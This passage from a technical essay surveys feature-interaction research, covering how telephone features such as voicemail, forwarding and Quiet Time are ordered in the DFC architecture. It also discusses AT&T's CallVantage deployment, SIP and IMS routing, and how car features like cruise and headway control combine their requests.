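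They then modelled the signalling in Promela, the input language of Spin, the model checker that Jackson and Zave had used on internal calls. Using Spin, they found that the protocol and its implementation met the specification on paths with at most one flowLink. According to the talk, larger configurations could not be model-checked. Zave and colleagues report that the SIP version is also only partially verified, although they call it "imprudent to trust an implementation without formal analysis and verification". Spin also checks a model, so it could miss a mistake that a programmer made when turning the model into a working server.

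Because the checks were limited to one flowLink, they don't cover the example that motivated the protocol. Bob's conversation with Dave needs two flowLinks, one in each server, and the difficulty was that both servers were acting at once. The calculation for Bob and Dave shows why the descriptors should converge on a longer path, but unlike Spin, which tries every possible sequence of events, it covers only one.

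An inductive proof could close the gap by showing that if paths of some length work, adding a flowLink preserves the property. Zave and Cheung suggested that the cases Spin can check might supply lemmas for such a proof. There was a precedent in *Compositional Reasoning for Port-based Distributed Systems*, where Juarez Dominguez and Day (2005) combined model checking with theorem proving to verify properties of DFC's call protocol for chains with an unknown number of boxes. That protocol sets up and ends internal calls, so their result doesn't establish that sound reaches the right telephone when several servers are changing its path.

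## Voicemail, Quiet Time and blocking: how to choose the order

The conventions for addresses and sound apply to any feature, so engineers don't have to revise them when they add one. But the precedence relation, boxPrec, needs an entry for every pair of features whose order matters, and DFC's rules don't help engineers choose the entries. Comparing the possible orders of Bob's voicemail and forwarding was easy because there were only two.

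Zave gives a harder example with five features. A subscriber should be able to combine them freely and switch them on or off at any time, even if different people built them. One is voicemail, and the others work as follows:

- Call Blocking plays a ringing tone to callers on a blocked list but rings no telephone.
- Selective Call Forwarding forwards only the calls that the subscriber picks out, such as those from one person.
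- Quiet Time tells callers that the subscriber doesn't wish to be disturbed, asks whether the call is urgent, and disconnects anyone who says no.
- Parallel Ringing rings several telephones and sends back a busy signal only if every attempt fails.

Zave lists four things that might go wrong when Bob has all five features. An engineer can prevent each one by putting one box before another on the path from the caller to Bob's telephone. Five boxes can appear in 5! = 120 orders, and the last column shows how many remain after each constraint.

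| What goes wrong | Constraint that prevents it | Orders left |
|---|---|---|
| A blocked caller gets no answer, so voicemail invites a message | Blocking before voicemail | 60 |
| Nobody answers a forwarded call, but the forwarding has removed Bob's voicemail | Voicemail before forwarding | 20 |
| Quiet Time turns away a caller whose calls Bob had chosen to forward | Forwarding before Quiet Time | 5 |
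| Bob's telephone is busy, and voicemail answers while his other telephones are ringing | Voicemail before Parallel Ringing | 3 |

The first three constraints concern the setup message, and the last concerns the busy signal, which travels the other way. Parallel Ringing therefore has to be nearer Bob's telephone than voicemail is, so that it can absorb the busy signal while another telephone is still ringing.

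The three remaining orders all begin with blocking and voicemail and put forwarding before Quiet Time. They differ only in the position of Parallel Ringing. If Parallel Ringing comes before Quiet Time, only the branch to Bob's own telephone passes through the Quiet Time box, so his other telephones ring whether or not the call is urgent. Putting Quiet Time before Parallel Ringing prevents this and leaves one order: blocking, voicemail, forwarding, Quiet Time, Parallel Ringing.

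Suppose Dave calls Bob one evening when Quiet Time is on. Dave isn't on the blocked list, so the blocking box passes the setup message to voicemail, which passes it on and waits. Bob forwards only Alice's calls, so the forwarding box also passes it on. Quiet Time prompts Dave to say whether the call is urgent, and he says it is. Parallel Ringing tries Bob's home telephone, which is busy, and his mobile, where Bob rejects the call. Since both attempts failed, Parallel Ringing sends back a busy signal, which passes through the Quiet Time and forwarding boxes to voicemail. Voicemail then takes Dave's message.

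If Alice calls instead, the forwarding box sends her call to Carol, and the router drops Quiet Time and Parallel Ringing from the chain. Bob's voicemail stays in the chain and takes the call if nobody answers at Carol's end.

The final sequence of the five features fixes the order of all ten pairs, although the engineer considered only five of those pairs. Most of the others are harmless. For instance, blocking comes before forwarding, so a blocked caller can't reach Carol through Bob. But voicemail also comes before Quiet Time, so if Quiet Time turns callers away with a busy signal, voicemail will receive the signal and invite them to leave a message. Some subscribers would welcome these messages, and others wouldn't.

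### Ordering kinds of feature

This method requires someone to think of the failures, which is feasible for five features but not for several hundred. In 2005, Zimmer and Atlee, at the University of Waterloo, tried ordering categories of features instead. They collected more than 300 features from customer-service manuals, research papers, and benchmarks and contests for detection tools. After merging versions of the same feature, they had 35 distinct ones. They sorted these into 12 categories by purpose and ranked the categories by their distance from the subscriber's telephone.

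The ranking is a partial order. The table gives one sequence that agrees with it, starting at the telephone and ending at the network.

| Category | Example | Reason for its place |
|---|---|---|
| Source authentication | A password for using a line remotely | Callers must prove who they are before using any other feature |
| Target redirect | Forwarding to wherever the subscriber is | The subscriber's other features should join the call before it moves |
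| Multiplex | Call Waiting | Boxes between it and the telephone may need changes to recognise a second call |
| Presentation | Caller ID | It shouldn't display calls that another feature has refused |
| Set outcome | Make Set Busy, which makes a free line appear busy | Voicemail must be able to receive its busy signal |
| Redial | Return Call | It should record calls even if they fail |
| Alias | Personal Directory | It must turn a number into a name before Caller ID displays it |
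| Delegate | Voicemail | Calls that an agent handles need no record for calling back |
| Filter | A menu that directs callers to the right person | Its questions may reveal private information, so blocked callers shouldn't hear them |
| Blocking | Originating Call Screening | It must check the full number of every call that other features place |
| Source redirect | Calling from home through an office number | The features of the old number should join before the number changes |
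| Billing | Charging for each leg of a call | It needs to know the next address |

Zave's five features provide a small test of the ranking. Call Blocking is in the "blocking" category, and voicemail and forwarding to Carol are both in "delegate". Quiet Time is probably in "set outcome", since it refuses calls on Bob's behalf, and Parallel Ringing is probably in "target redirect", since it looks for Bob. For an incoming call, the categories therefore give the same order as the list of failures, except that an engineer still has to put voicemail before forwarding because both are delegates.

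The ranking gives a worse result if Bob forwards Alice's calls to his own mobile. This forwarding is target redirection, which comes after Quiet Time, so Alice has to say whether her call is urgent even though Bob has arranged for her to get through.

Billing poses a different problem because its box must come after source redirection to know which address the call goes to next. But once a feature redirects a call, the router stops adding boxes for the old address, so it never adds the billing box. Zimmer and Atlee acknowledge this contradiction and conclude that the router would have to add billing as a special case whenever a call leaves an address.

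Grouping features into categories leaves engineers about a fifth as many pairs to consider. The 35 features make 595 pairs. In their conference slides, Zimmer and Atlee count 55 pairs within categories, and the 12 categories make another 66. To add a feature, an engineer chooses its category and compares it with the other features there. The largest category had only six distinct features.

### From 479 million orders to 399

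In the 2012 journal article, Zimmer and Atlee automated the ranking. They placed 268 of 352 features in 14 categories, after splitting some categories into versions for incoming and outgoing calls. They left out the other 84, which include features of the telephone itself, features that let customers manage their subscriptions, and emergency features, which a specialist needs to check against the law.

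Zimmer and Atlee judged each order by ten principles. Four are hard, meaning an acceptable order can never violate them. Calls to or from blocked numbers must fail, users must prove their identity before using features, somebody must pay for each leg of a call, and the network must receive a real address. The other six are soft, such as the principle that features should use names instead of numbers where possible, and the best order violates as few of them as possible.

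They wrote a program in Prolog, a language for logical deduction, to test the orders. A small set of rules represents each category, and the program simulates calls through a chain of these rule sets, trying different callee actions, such as answering or ignoring the call. Suppose a caller dials "Tina" and source redirection comes before the alias feature. The call then leaves for another address while its target is still a name, which the network can't route. This violates a hard principle, so the program rejects the order.

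Twelve categories can appear in 12! = 479,001,600 orders. The program first tests each pair in both orders, for a total of 132 tests. If A before B causes a violation, it can discard every complete order with A before B, which is half of them. After this step, only 399 complete orders remained for simulation. Zimmer and Atlee merged the best of these into a partial order that matched the one they had worked out by hand, except that it lacked the rule that filters act before delegates, which none of the principles required. Writing the program also led them to add two principles that their manual analysis had missed.

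Zimmer and Atlee prove that any sequence of features that follows an optimal category order is optimal according to the principles. The proof assumes that a category's combined features behave like its representative, and it excludes conflicts within a category. It also can't establish that the principles are the right ones, and the missing rule about filters is an example of this limit. A second theorem covers calls that pass through several addresses, where Zave's address rules take priority and may change the usual order of the categories.

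In the 2007 doctoral thesis *Prioritizing Features Through Categorization*, Zimmer estimates that the category method takes about 1/10⁵⁵ of one per cent of the effort of the traditional method. The traditional method here means trying every possible order of the features, which no engineer would do. The journal article makes a fairer comparison, using 58 features from the equipment maker Nortel. Testing each pair both ways takes 58 × 57 = 3,306 tests, while the category method takes about 590, over 80% fewer.

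Even this figure is based on the assumption that the work within categories is insignificant because a designer stops at the first acceptable order. Zimmer and Atlee also say that only a human expert can order the features within a category. One of Nortel's lists contains 36 delegate features, which make 630 pairs. Most of the expected conflicts are within categories, since features with similar purposes tend to respond to the same events. The automated part deals mainly with unexpected conflicts, which an engineer is likely to miss.

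Zimmer's thesis acknowledges that an expert may still have to review the result and that the running time grows factorially with the number of categories. Going from 12 categories to 14 multiplies the number of possible orders by 182, although the pairwise tests would eliminate most of them.

### Priorities without a chain

A chain makes features respond one after another even when they could respond together. Hay and Atlee objected in *Composing Features and Resolving Interactions* (2000) that this can make a feature miss events, as Return Call does when voicemail takes the call first. Their method keeps the priorities between features but doesn't arrange them in a chain.

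In their model, features read and change a shared set of statements, such as "Alice is connected to Bob". Each feature consists of transitions, which are rules with a condition and a list of changes. When an event satisfies the conditions of several transitions, the composition operator considers them in order of priority. It accepts each transition whose changes are compatible with those already accepted, then carries out all the accepted transitions at once. Return Call could record a number while voicemail answered, whichever had priority.

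Some conflicts arise between events at different times, so Hay and Atlee added a second operator that also enforces invariants, which are conditions that a feature requires to hold until it withdraws them. When Alice picks up her telephone, the feature that hides her number asserts an invariant that it stays hidden from everyone else on the call. Later, when Bob's telephone rings, a Caller ID transition would display the number. If the hiding feature has priority, the operator blocks this transition. Bob's telephone still rings, because ringing belongs to the basic service and doesn't break the invariant.

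The invariant for call screening is that the caller has no connection to anyone on the screening list, however the connection comes about. This applies to the child who would otherwise reach 909 by dialling a friend. In Hay and Atlee's version of the case, the friend's line is busy and forwards the call. Call screening checks the new number as if the caller had dialled it, and blocks the call.

These invariants are called weak because a higher-priority feature can break them. For example, an emergency call can reach a line despite screening, while the invariant still restricts lower-priority features.

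Screening works better here than in DFC because Alice's feature can read the forwarded number. But the friend can't keep that number private, and features from different companies would all need access to the same statements. The composition operators also require a total order of priority, which someone still has to choose. Hay and Atlee reported no difficulty in ranking a set of benchmark features so that the results seemed reasonable, but they judged their own ranking and had not yet compared the results with what users expect.

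### Constraints that go in a circle

The constraints on Zave's five features are compatible, but Bob could easily add one that conflicts with them. If he wants Quiet Time to be final, so that callers who say their call isn't urgent can't leave a message, Quiet Time has to come before voicemail. But voicemail has to come before forwarding, and forwarding before Quiet Time. No order satisfies all three constraints, although any two are compatible.

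Lesaint, Mehta and colleagues (2014), in *Developing Approaches for Solving a Telecommunications Feature Subscription Problem*, studied what a telephone company should do with such a request. In their scheme, the company publishes a catalogue of features with rules about their order, and customers choose features and can add their own rules. A program can quickly check whether the combined rules contain a cycle. The catalogue can also rule out having two features together by requiring each to come before the other, which creates a cycle.

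When the rules contain a cycle, the program searches for the closest request that works. It can remove features or the customer's own rules, but not the company's. Bob could withdraw his rule about Quiet Time or give up one of the three features. Lesaint and colleagues prove that finding the best removal is NP-hard, so no known method is guaranteed to stay fast as requests grow. Bob's request has only five features and a few rules, so a computer can try every possible removal.

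Splitting a feature sometimes removes a cycle. Zimmer and Atlee originally had one redirect category, and found no place in the ranking that suited both outgoing and incoming calls. They split it into two categories, which are now near opposite ends of the ranking. This worked because the two categories do different jobs. Splitting Quiet Time wouldn't help Bob, because his rules all concern the same job. An engineer could instead make Quiet Time send a "refused" signal that voicemail ignores, but the voicemail programmer would then have to allow for Quiet Time.

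### Different orders on different days

Forwarding came before Quiet Time because Bob wanted Alice's calls to get through. If he forwards her calls to his own mobile, he may want Forwarding first during a meeting but Quiet Time first at night, when even Alice should have to say that her call is urgent. A single boxPrec entry can't provide both orders. Mid-Call Move and Call Waiting had the same problem, because Bob sometimes wants to move both callers and sometimes only one.

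An engineer could put a copy of the forwarding box on each side of Quiet Time and let Bob choose which one is active. Each copy has a fixed place, so the rules contain no cycle. Bob has to remember to change the setting, but he is the only person who knows whether he is in a meeting or asleep. The company could instead change the setting automatically at a fixed hour, but the setting would be wrong whenever he worked late.

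### Who decides

The order of features can also move business from one company to another. In the earlier example, Bob paid for Call Forwarding on Busy but couldn't use it, because voicemail was nearer his line and answered first. A company that charges for each message would want its voicemail in that position. Categories limit this competition by assigning positions according to purpose, but Zimmer and Atlee admit that choosing categories is subjective. A vendor could claim a position next to the telephone by describing its voicemail as a way of finding the subscriber.

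Somebody therefore has to judge such claims. In Lesaint and colleagues' scheme, the company that publishes the catalogue judges them, and its rules override the customer's. That is reasonable if the company is neutral, but it may sell features of its own.

Companies have less to agree on when their features serve different people. Zave's address rules put Bob's features and Carol's in separate zones, so the companies that supply them don't need a shared precedence list. Some features still reach across zones, such as Make Set Busy Override, which lets a caller get through to someone who is using Make Set Busy. Zimmer and Atlee implement it by extending Make Set Busy to respond to a disabling signal from the caller's side. Reordering the boxes can't produce this behaviour. The company that sells Make Set Busy also has to decide whose signals to trust.

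Companies could also leave the choice of order to a feature manager, which would let them keep their designs secret. Zimmer and Atlee describe one by Tsang and Magill that predicts the result of each order and picks the order with the fewest conflicts. Tsang and Magill tested it on at most four features, which have 24 possible orders, whereas ten features have more than 3.6 million.

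## AT&T CallVantage: what happened when the architecture was deployed

The first idea for DFC came in December 1996. Jackson and Zave worked out the telephone version during 1997 and spent 1998 on early applications and analysis. In early 1999, Chris Ramming started a project at AT&T to implement DFC on internet technology. According to AT&T, the project's six founding members, including Jackson and Zave, had a first version running within the year. They named the implementation BoxOS.

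In early 2002 Gerald Karam started a second project, to build internet telephone services for clients inside the company. A year later Zave described a team of eight, with some contract programmers, that had produced an "astounding variety of features", partly by reusing code from earlier demonstrations. She also claimed that the team had the coolest demo at a recent trade show.

The team then delivered eleven advanced features in two months for a customer trial of CallVantage. AT&T launched the service in March 2004 for $39.99 a month, at first only in New Jersey, according to Converge Digest's *AT&T Launches its Consumer "CallVantage" VoIP* (2004). Customers made calls through a small adaptor plugged into their broadband connection. The documentary director Errol Morris made the commercials, and three of the engineers appeared in them.

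### What the builders reported

Nine members of the team described the experience at a conference in 2005. By then CallVantage had 15 named features, and Bond and colleagues had usually written one type of feature box for each. A typical call between two subscribers passed through about 20 boxes. Twenty boxes in a single chain need 21 internal calls, and the router has to choose a destination for each.

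Some boxes worked around faulty equipment rather than providing features that customers would recognise. CallVantage depended on switches, gateways, adaptors and media servers from other suppliers, and Bond and colleagues called all of this technology immature. When a piece of equipment behaved badly, they often added a box to compensate. They wanted such decisions to be easy to reverse, and DFC's optional boxes suited this well because the team could remove a box without changing the features once the supplier fixed the fault.

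Bond and colleagues reported very few bugs in the feature code itself. They analysed feature interactions while writing requirements and code, and they found it easy to expand or cut back features in later releases. Most of the maintenance came from frequent problems integrating with other equipment.

Writing the boxes was harder than combining them. In *Audio Feature Interactions*, the 2007 talk on prompts and tones, Zave said that the techniques worked in CallVantage but that the modules were "really difficult to program". They were difficult because each box has to work correctly in any context, so its programmer can't assume anything about what the rest of the system is doing, and signals may arrive from either side in any order. To make this easier, the team created StratoSIP, a programming language that handles most of this concurrency automatically.

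### How strong the evidence is

Almost all of these findings come from the people who built the system, and there is little outside evidence. The Associated Press' *AT&T to shut down Internet phone service* (2009) reports 53,000 subscribers at the end of 2004, the last figure AT&T disclosed. AT&T's researchers later put the number at 100,000, and Radizeski (2009), in *AT&T Closing CallVantage Service*, gives 150,000 without a source. Radizeski, a telecommunications consultant who had been a customer since 2004, praised the quality and the features, which included forwarding, simultaneous ringing and click-to-dial. The service also won two industry awards, for its voice quality and its advanced features. DFC deserves some credit for the features, but voice quality depends mostly on the network and the equipment at each end.

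These numbers show that DFC could support a commercial service, but it is much less clear whether it did so better than another architecture would have.

Bond and colleagues said all indications were that their speed was unprecedented, but they gave no figures for other teams. The two months also exclude a lot of preparation. The team had been improving BoxOS since 1999 and building services with it since 2002, and Zave had already mentioned how much code it could reuse. Their speed is also hard to compare with that of the large telephone switch's developers, who produced one line of code per meeting, because those developers were changing a system with decades of old features and the CallVantage team started without any.

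Eleven features make 55 pairs and fifteen make 105, few enough for a few experts, including one of the architecture's inventors, to consider by hand, especially if they wrote all the features themselves. A modular architecture should help the most on a switch with a thousand features from many authors. CallVantage didn't test DFC at that scale, or with features from companies that kept their designs secret.

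"Few bugs in feature code" is compatible with a fair number of bad interactions, depending on how the maintenance team sorted its complaints. For example, Carol heard no ringing tone when she added Alice to a call. This is a feature interaction by Zave's definition, but a team could reasonably file the complaint under integration.

A fair comparison would have needed a second, equally skilled team with its own reusable code to build the same features for the same equipment without DFC. An outside observer would have counted the hours both teams worked, measured delays under load, and recorded every complaint about a problem that occurred only when two or more features were present. The most useful measurements would have come later, when programmers who had not written the first fifteen features added a sixteenth.

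The nearest thing to this is the teleconferencing service the team later built for AT&T's own employees. AT&T's researchers say it carried millions of minutes of conversation each working day. Even one million minutes spread over eight hours would mean about 2,100 people on the line at any moment. In *Experience with modularity in an advanced teleconferencing service deployment*, Cheung and Smith (2009), who both belonged to the CallVantage team, describe designing the service under two frameworks, an early implementation of DFC and a Java standard called SIP Servlets. The two designs were very different, but Cheung and Smith attribute this partly to the maturity of the requirements as well as to the frameworks, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the architecture.

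### The cost in speed

A chain of 20 boxes does more work than a single program that knows every feature. In their work on media control, Zave and Cheung assumed that a message takes 34 milliseconds to travel and a server takes 20 to respond. With those delays, if each box ran on its own server, a setup message would take 21 × 34 + 20 × 20 = 1,114 milliseconds to reach the other telephone. Running all of a subscriber's boxes on one server, as Zave describes in the 2011 patent application, leaves only three trips between machines and cuts the total to 502 milliseconds. Most of that is processing time, which better software can reduce.

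Bond and colleagues said they had struggled throughout the project to improve the performance of what was still a research prototype. By 2005 they considered its performance comparable to the alternatives and thought the penalty for modularity was becoming negligible. They published no measurements with these claims. Zave had already called the performance comparable in 2003, so either matching the alternatives became harder as customers arrived or the earlier judgement was generous.

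Performance was also one reason the industry was unenthusiastic about DFC. Bond and colleagues wrote that DFC was a "radical and unpopular technology", even within AT&T, because they put modularity and composition above performance and the use of industry standards. Many engineers would call that the wrong order of priorities for a telephone company, whose service has to connect to everyone else's. The team responded by moving DFC onto the standard that everyone else was using.

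### From DFC to a SIP standard

That standard was SIP, which uses plain-text messages laid out rather like e-mail headers. To call Bob, Alice's telephone sends an `INVITE` message containing his address. Bob's telephone replies with a code for "ringing" and, when he picks up, a code for success. Either telephone can later send `BYE` to end the call. The software that starts or ends a call with these messages is called a user agent.

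Two main kinds of server can sit between the two telephones. A proxy passes messages on and can choose where to send them, which is enough for simple forwarding, but it can't answer a call or hang up. Voicemail and Call Waiting need a back-to-back user agent, which *Abstractions for Programming SIP* describes as a software process containing two or more user agents. It receives Alice's call as an endpoint and places a separate call from its other side, much as a feature box does with internal calls.

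SIP specifies the messages but not how several such programs should work together. In 2005 Bond and colleagues said that the SIP technology of the time couldn't support two full-featured servers in the same call.

The team found its opening in SIP Servlets, a standard for writing telephone applications in Java. A servlet is a small program that runs inside a container, which is a server program that handles the networking for it. Version 1.1 of the standard, known as JSR 289, added a component called the application router. Cheung and Purdy (2008), both members of the DFC team, describe how it selects an application for each request, and how they built a router that follows DFC's rules. A call proceeds like this:

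1. The container receives an `INVITE` and asks the application router which application should handle it.
2. The router returns the name of an application, the subscriber it will serve, and a region, which is originating, terminating or neutral.
3. The application does its job and sends the `INVITE` on, marked `NEW`, `CONTINUE` or `REVERSE`.
4. The container asks the router again, and hands back any notes the router made the last time. This repeats until the router has no more applications to name.

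Much of DFC is recognisable here. The originating and terminating regions correspond to the source and target zones, and the three markings match DFC's routing commands. As in DFC, an application doesn't choose its successor, so an operator can install a new application without editing the others.

The standard left out the part of DFC that settles feature interactions. It has no subscriptions and no equivalent of boxPrec, leaving both to whoever writes the router, and it doesn't require idle applications to be transparent. An operator can add all of this, as Cheung and Purdy did, or use the standard's simple default router.

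Alianza's *Application Router*, part of the manual for a telephone server, documents a default router that reads a fixed list of applications for each type of message and uses that list for every new request, with no conditional or per-user rules. Suppose the list for `INVITE` is Do Not Disturb and then forwarding, and Alice calls Bob, who forwards to Carol. The Do Not Disturb application checks Bob's settings and lets the call through. The forwarding application changes the target to Carol, the router reaches the end of the list, and Carol's telephone rings although she has Do Not Disturb switched on. DFC's router avoids this failure. Putting forwarding first would protect Carol from this call, but if she had forwarded her own calls to Dave, the router would already be past the forwarding application and the call would stop with her.

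An operator who wants a subscriber's own features applied has to write a custom router. JSR 289 permits this but does not require it, so a system can comply fully with the standard and still have the interactions that DFC was designed to prevent. *Sip Servlets Application Routing Guidelines and Best Practices* (2010), a blog post, reports wide adoption by telephone companies but calls application routing one of the most misunderstood parts of the specification. It says that people understood its function but misunderstood its use and consequences. This is unsurprising, since the standard makes it easy to chain programs but gives little guidance on when their order matters.

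In *SIP Application Composition Framework Based on Business Rules*, Ren, Wen and colleagues proposed filling the gap with business rules instead, which would let operators control the chain using complex conditions. They also discussed extending JSR 289 to support these rules. Such rules could put forwarding first during Bob's meetings and Quiet Time first at night, as he wants, which a fixed precedence can't. But somebody then has to check that the rules don't conflict with each other.

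The router lasted longer than CallVantage, the service that helped to inspire it. Oracle's *Developing SIP Applications* recommends the version 1.1 techniques for all new development and describes the older ones as deprecated. Oracle's *Composing SIP Applications*, written for a later release of the same server, gives the same advice about version 2.0, known as JSR 359.

### Priority numbers in mobile networks

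Mobile operators adopted a related design on a far larger scale. 3GPP, the standards body for mobile networks, specified the IP Multimedia Subsystem (IMS), the part of a network that sets up calls with SIP. IMS now handles voice calls on 4G and 5G phones. When Bob's phone registers, a server in the network fetches his service profile, which lists his initial filter criteria. Each criterion has a priority number, a condition such as "an `INVITE` addressed to Bob", and the address of an application server.

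For each new call, the network's server goes through Bob's criteria in order of priority. When a condition holds, the server sends the request to the corresponding application server, gets it back and continues down the list. Each criterion also specifies whether to continue or end the call if the application server doesn't respond. The 1998 version of DFC has no such provision, because Jackson and Zave assumed that a free box would always be available.

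| | DFC (1998) | SIP Servlets 1.1 | IMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What determines the order | A partial order that covers the whole network | The operator's router, or a fixed list | A priority number in each subscriber's profile |
| Whose features run | Those the caller and callee subscribe to | Depends on the router | Those in the caller's and callee's profiles |
| When a feature changes the callee | The router replaces the rest of the target zone | Depends on the router | The server abandons the old callee's list, and the new callee's list applies |
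| What a module must do when idle | Be transparent | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |

IMS would therefore apply Carol's Do Not Disturb to Alice's call. Like DFC, it would also drop any of Bob's features that come after the forwarding. Priority numbers put every pair of criteria in order, so IMS avoids the ambiguity caused by a missing boxPrec entry. However, the standard has no method for choosing the numbers well.

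A bigger difference is the size of the modules. Operators usually buy one telephony application server that contains most of the familiar features, from call forwarding to conferencing, so the filter criteria set the order of whole servers and the supplier's program determines what happens inside each one. 3GPP's specifications of individual services include sections on how each service interacts with the others, which is the pairwise work that Jackson and Zave wanted to avoid. This work seems manageable for a short, standardised list of services that changes slowly, which may be why operators felt little need for a more radical approach.

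### The end of CallVantage

AT&T stopped accepting new CallVantage customers in the summer of 2008, told existing ones in April 2009 that the service would close, and disconnected them in phases. *AT&T hangs up on Internet telephone service* (Los Angeles Times, 2009) reports that its writer's own line was due to be cut off on 17 November. An AT&T spokesman told the Associated Press that the company was concentrating on other technologies.

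The closure is weak evidence about DFC. AT&T was a long-distance company when it launched CallVantage, which let it compete for local calls. SBC, a large local telephone company, then bought AT&T and took its name, so the merged company had its own local lines to sell. It offered its next internet telephone service only within its own territory, to households that also took its television and internet package. Verizon closed a similar service in the same year, as customers moved to mobile telephones and cable companies. In *No More AT&T Callvantage*, the technology writer Om Malik called the service surprisingly good but thought the company had never really committed to it.

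By the same reasoning, though, the service's early success is also weak evidence about DFC, because customers bought cheap calls with useful features, and few could have known or cared how the boxes fitted together.

### Zave's assessment in 2010

Zave's 2010 paper *Modularity in Distributed Feature Composition*, written for a book on Jackson's work, evaluates DFC based on 12 years of experience and the two deployed systems. According to *About Feature Interaction*, the paper sorts feature interactions into five classes and explains how DFC manages each.

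In the FAQ, Zave uses "managing" interactions to mean detecting potential ones, telling good from bad, preventing the bad ones and enabling the good ones. Only prevention and enabling can be built into an architecture, and only partly. The claim that DFC manages five classes of interaction is therefore weaker than a claim that it excludes them, and engineers still have to make decisions about order.

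Zave's scheme for mid-call features, the least understood kind, appeared in 2011, but CallVantage had offered Mid-Call Move and Ten-Way Calling from the beginning. The team must have worked out those interactions case by case. The features apparently worked, which suggests that some of the success credited to the architecture was due to the engineers' skill.

Researchers kept looking for detection tools after DFC was developed. *About Feature Interaction* lists a 2007 paper by Nejati, Sabetzadeh, Zave and colleagues on comparing the programs of different features within DFC, in the hope that this could lead to an algorithm for detecting some classes of interaction. The architecture makes this easier because every box uses the same signals, so the tool needs to look only at what two boxes do with them.

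### Telephones that need not obey

The filter criteria and the application router both assume that calls pass through the operator's servers. Lennox and Schulzrinne argue in *Feature Interaction in Internet Telephony* that internet calls often don't have to, because any device can contact any other directly and a telephone uses the same protocol to talk to a server as to another telephone. Alice's child can install a program that calls the friend's device directly. The screening box in Alice's source zone then never receives the setup message, so rules about the order of boxes don't help.

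They describe several similar problems. Addresses cost almost nothing, so a caller whom Carol has blocked can call again from a new one. Amateurs can write and install features in an afternoon without thinking about interactions, and competing companies have no interest in cooperating to resolve them. The telephones track the state of a call themselves, so the network can't hold an emergency call open if the caller's telephone ends it.

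In reply, Zave proposes enforcing the rules within a part of the network that an operator controls, and the 2011 patent application assumes that all features run in the network's servers. How well this works depends on whether the user wants the feature. Bob wants his own voicemail, forwarding and Do Not Disturb to apply, so he can keep his device number private and set his telephone to accept calls only from his own server. Every call to him then has to pass through his target zone, whatever equipment the caller has. Features that restrict their own user, such as parental controls, are much harder to enforce. Lennox and Schulzrinne suggest adding a firewall that lets the telephone contact only the approved server, but that works only on a network the parent controls.

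They propose strong authentication to stop blocked callers from getting through with new addresses. They concede that it fails as long as people accept calls from strangers who haven't authenticated themselves, which most people who run a business have to do.

Some of their cases involve no attempt to evade anything, such as when a server rings two of a person's telephones at once and voicemail answers before the person can. CallVantage dealt with this by putting an Answer Confirm box on each branch. The box relies only on a key press, so it works even if the voicemail belongs to another company.

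Timers create a harder case. A SIP request can specify how long it stays valid, say 20 seconds. When the time runs out, one server on the path sends the call to voicemail, and another replies with a web page of other ways to get in touch. Both timers are nominally the same length, so which server acts first depends on their clocks and processing speed. DFC's rules wouldn't prevent this race, because they determine which box receives a signal first but let each box run its own timer. An engineer responsible for both servers could shorten one of the timers, but if the servers belong to different companies, neither company may know about the other's timer.

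Lennox and Schulzrinne's last remedy is an independent service that would place test calls to a customer under various conditions, so the customer could find out whether the features behaved as intended. It doesn't depend on anybody following rules. The tests would catch the two timers if the testers thought to let a call ring for long enough. But the tests would give no assurance about conditions the testers didn't try, and the customer would have to repeat them whenever any company on the path changed its software.

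## Cars: several features acting on one brake

A feature's position in a DFC chain determines its priority because signals reach one box before the next. A car has no call path along which to arrange its features. Cruise control holds the speed the driver has set, headway control keeps a safe distance from the car in front, and speed limit control keeps the car within the legal limit. All three read the sensors at the same moment, many times a second, and act on the car's acceleration. If engineers chained them and cruise control absorbed the sensor readings, as voicemail absorbs a busy signal, headway control would never detect the car in front.

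Features can also affect each other through the car itself. Traction control brakes a wheel that has started to slip. Cruise control then increases engine power to recover the lost speed, and the driver feels the car surge. The remedy Atlee lists is to advise drivers not to use cruise control on slippery roads. On the 2010 Toyota Prius, a bad interaction between the anti-lock brakes and the hybrid brakes, which recover energy for the battery, increased the stopping distance. Atlee cites 62 reported crashes and 12 injuries.

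### One rule for each variable

Bocovich and Atlee (2014), in *Variable-Specific Resolutions for Feature Interactions*, proposed combining the features' requests instead of ordering the features. Each quantity that the software can set, such as acceleration or steering angle, is a controlled variable with its own resolver, a small program that turns all the requests for that variable into one result. The system repeats the same cycle:

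1. Every feature reads the sensors and issues its requests, in parallel with the others.
2. The system sorts the requests by the variable they would change.
3. Each resolver combines the requests for its variable.
4. The car carries out the results.

The features have no information about one another. A resolver receives the requested values and a category for each, such as driver, safety or non-safety, but not the names or number of the features that sent them. Bocovich and Atlee examined 24 automotive features and found that they changed only eight variables. Six of these were changed by more than one feature, so the engineers needed six rules, even though 24 features make 276 pairs.

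| Variable | Whose requests count first | How the resolver combines them |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | Driver, then safety, then the rest | Lowest value |
| Steering angle | Driver, then the rest | Average |
| Brake pressure | Safety, then driver, then the rest | Highest value, but the average of safety requests if the car is swaying |
| Warning light | No categories | Each in turn, strongest first |
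| Warning chime | No categories | Most urgent |
| Cabin air flow | Air quality, then temperature | Highest value |

Bocovich and Atlee prove that the resolvers' outputs never conflict. All requests for a variable go to one resolver, which issues one value or one sequence of values, and no two resolvers control the same variable. The proof is sound but covers only contradictory instructions given in the same cycle. It does not show that the chosen value is sensible, which depends on the resolver's rule. The developer also has to show that the rule gives exactly one answer for any set of requests.

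### Why the order doesn't matter

Suppose cruise control requests an acceleration of +1.0 m/s², headway control −2.0 and speed limit control −0.5, where a negative number means slowing down. A program usually combines such numbers two at a time, starting with any pair.

| First pair | Third request | Lowest value | Average, taken two at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1.0 and −2.0 | −0.5 | −2.0 | −0.5 |
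| +1.0 and −0.5 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −0.875 |
| −2.0 and −0.5 | +1.0 | −2.0 | −0.125 |

The lowest value is always −2.0 because taking a minimum is commutative, min(a, b) = min(b, a), and associative, min(min(a, b), c) = min(a, min(b, c)). An operation with both properties combines any number of requests to the same result in any order. Averaging two numbers is commutative but not associative, so the third column varies. A steering resolver can avoid this by adding all the requests and then dividing by their number, since addition has both properties. The modelling language Modelica relies on addition in the same way for physical flows.

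If the three features stood in a chain instead of in parallel, and each passed on the lower of its own request and the one it received, the result would still be −2.0 in every order. Order matters in DFC because a box can absorb a signal, so the next box never receives it.

Taking the minimum is also useful because repeating a request doesn't change the result, whereas it can change an average. If one feature requests 4° to the left and another requests 0°, the average is 2° left. A third request for 0° reduces this to 1.3°, and each further one reduces it more. An average can also be worse than either request. If one feature steers 10° left around an obstacle and another steers 10° right, the average is straight ahead, toward the obstacle.

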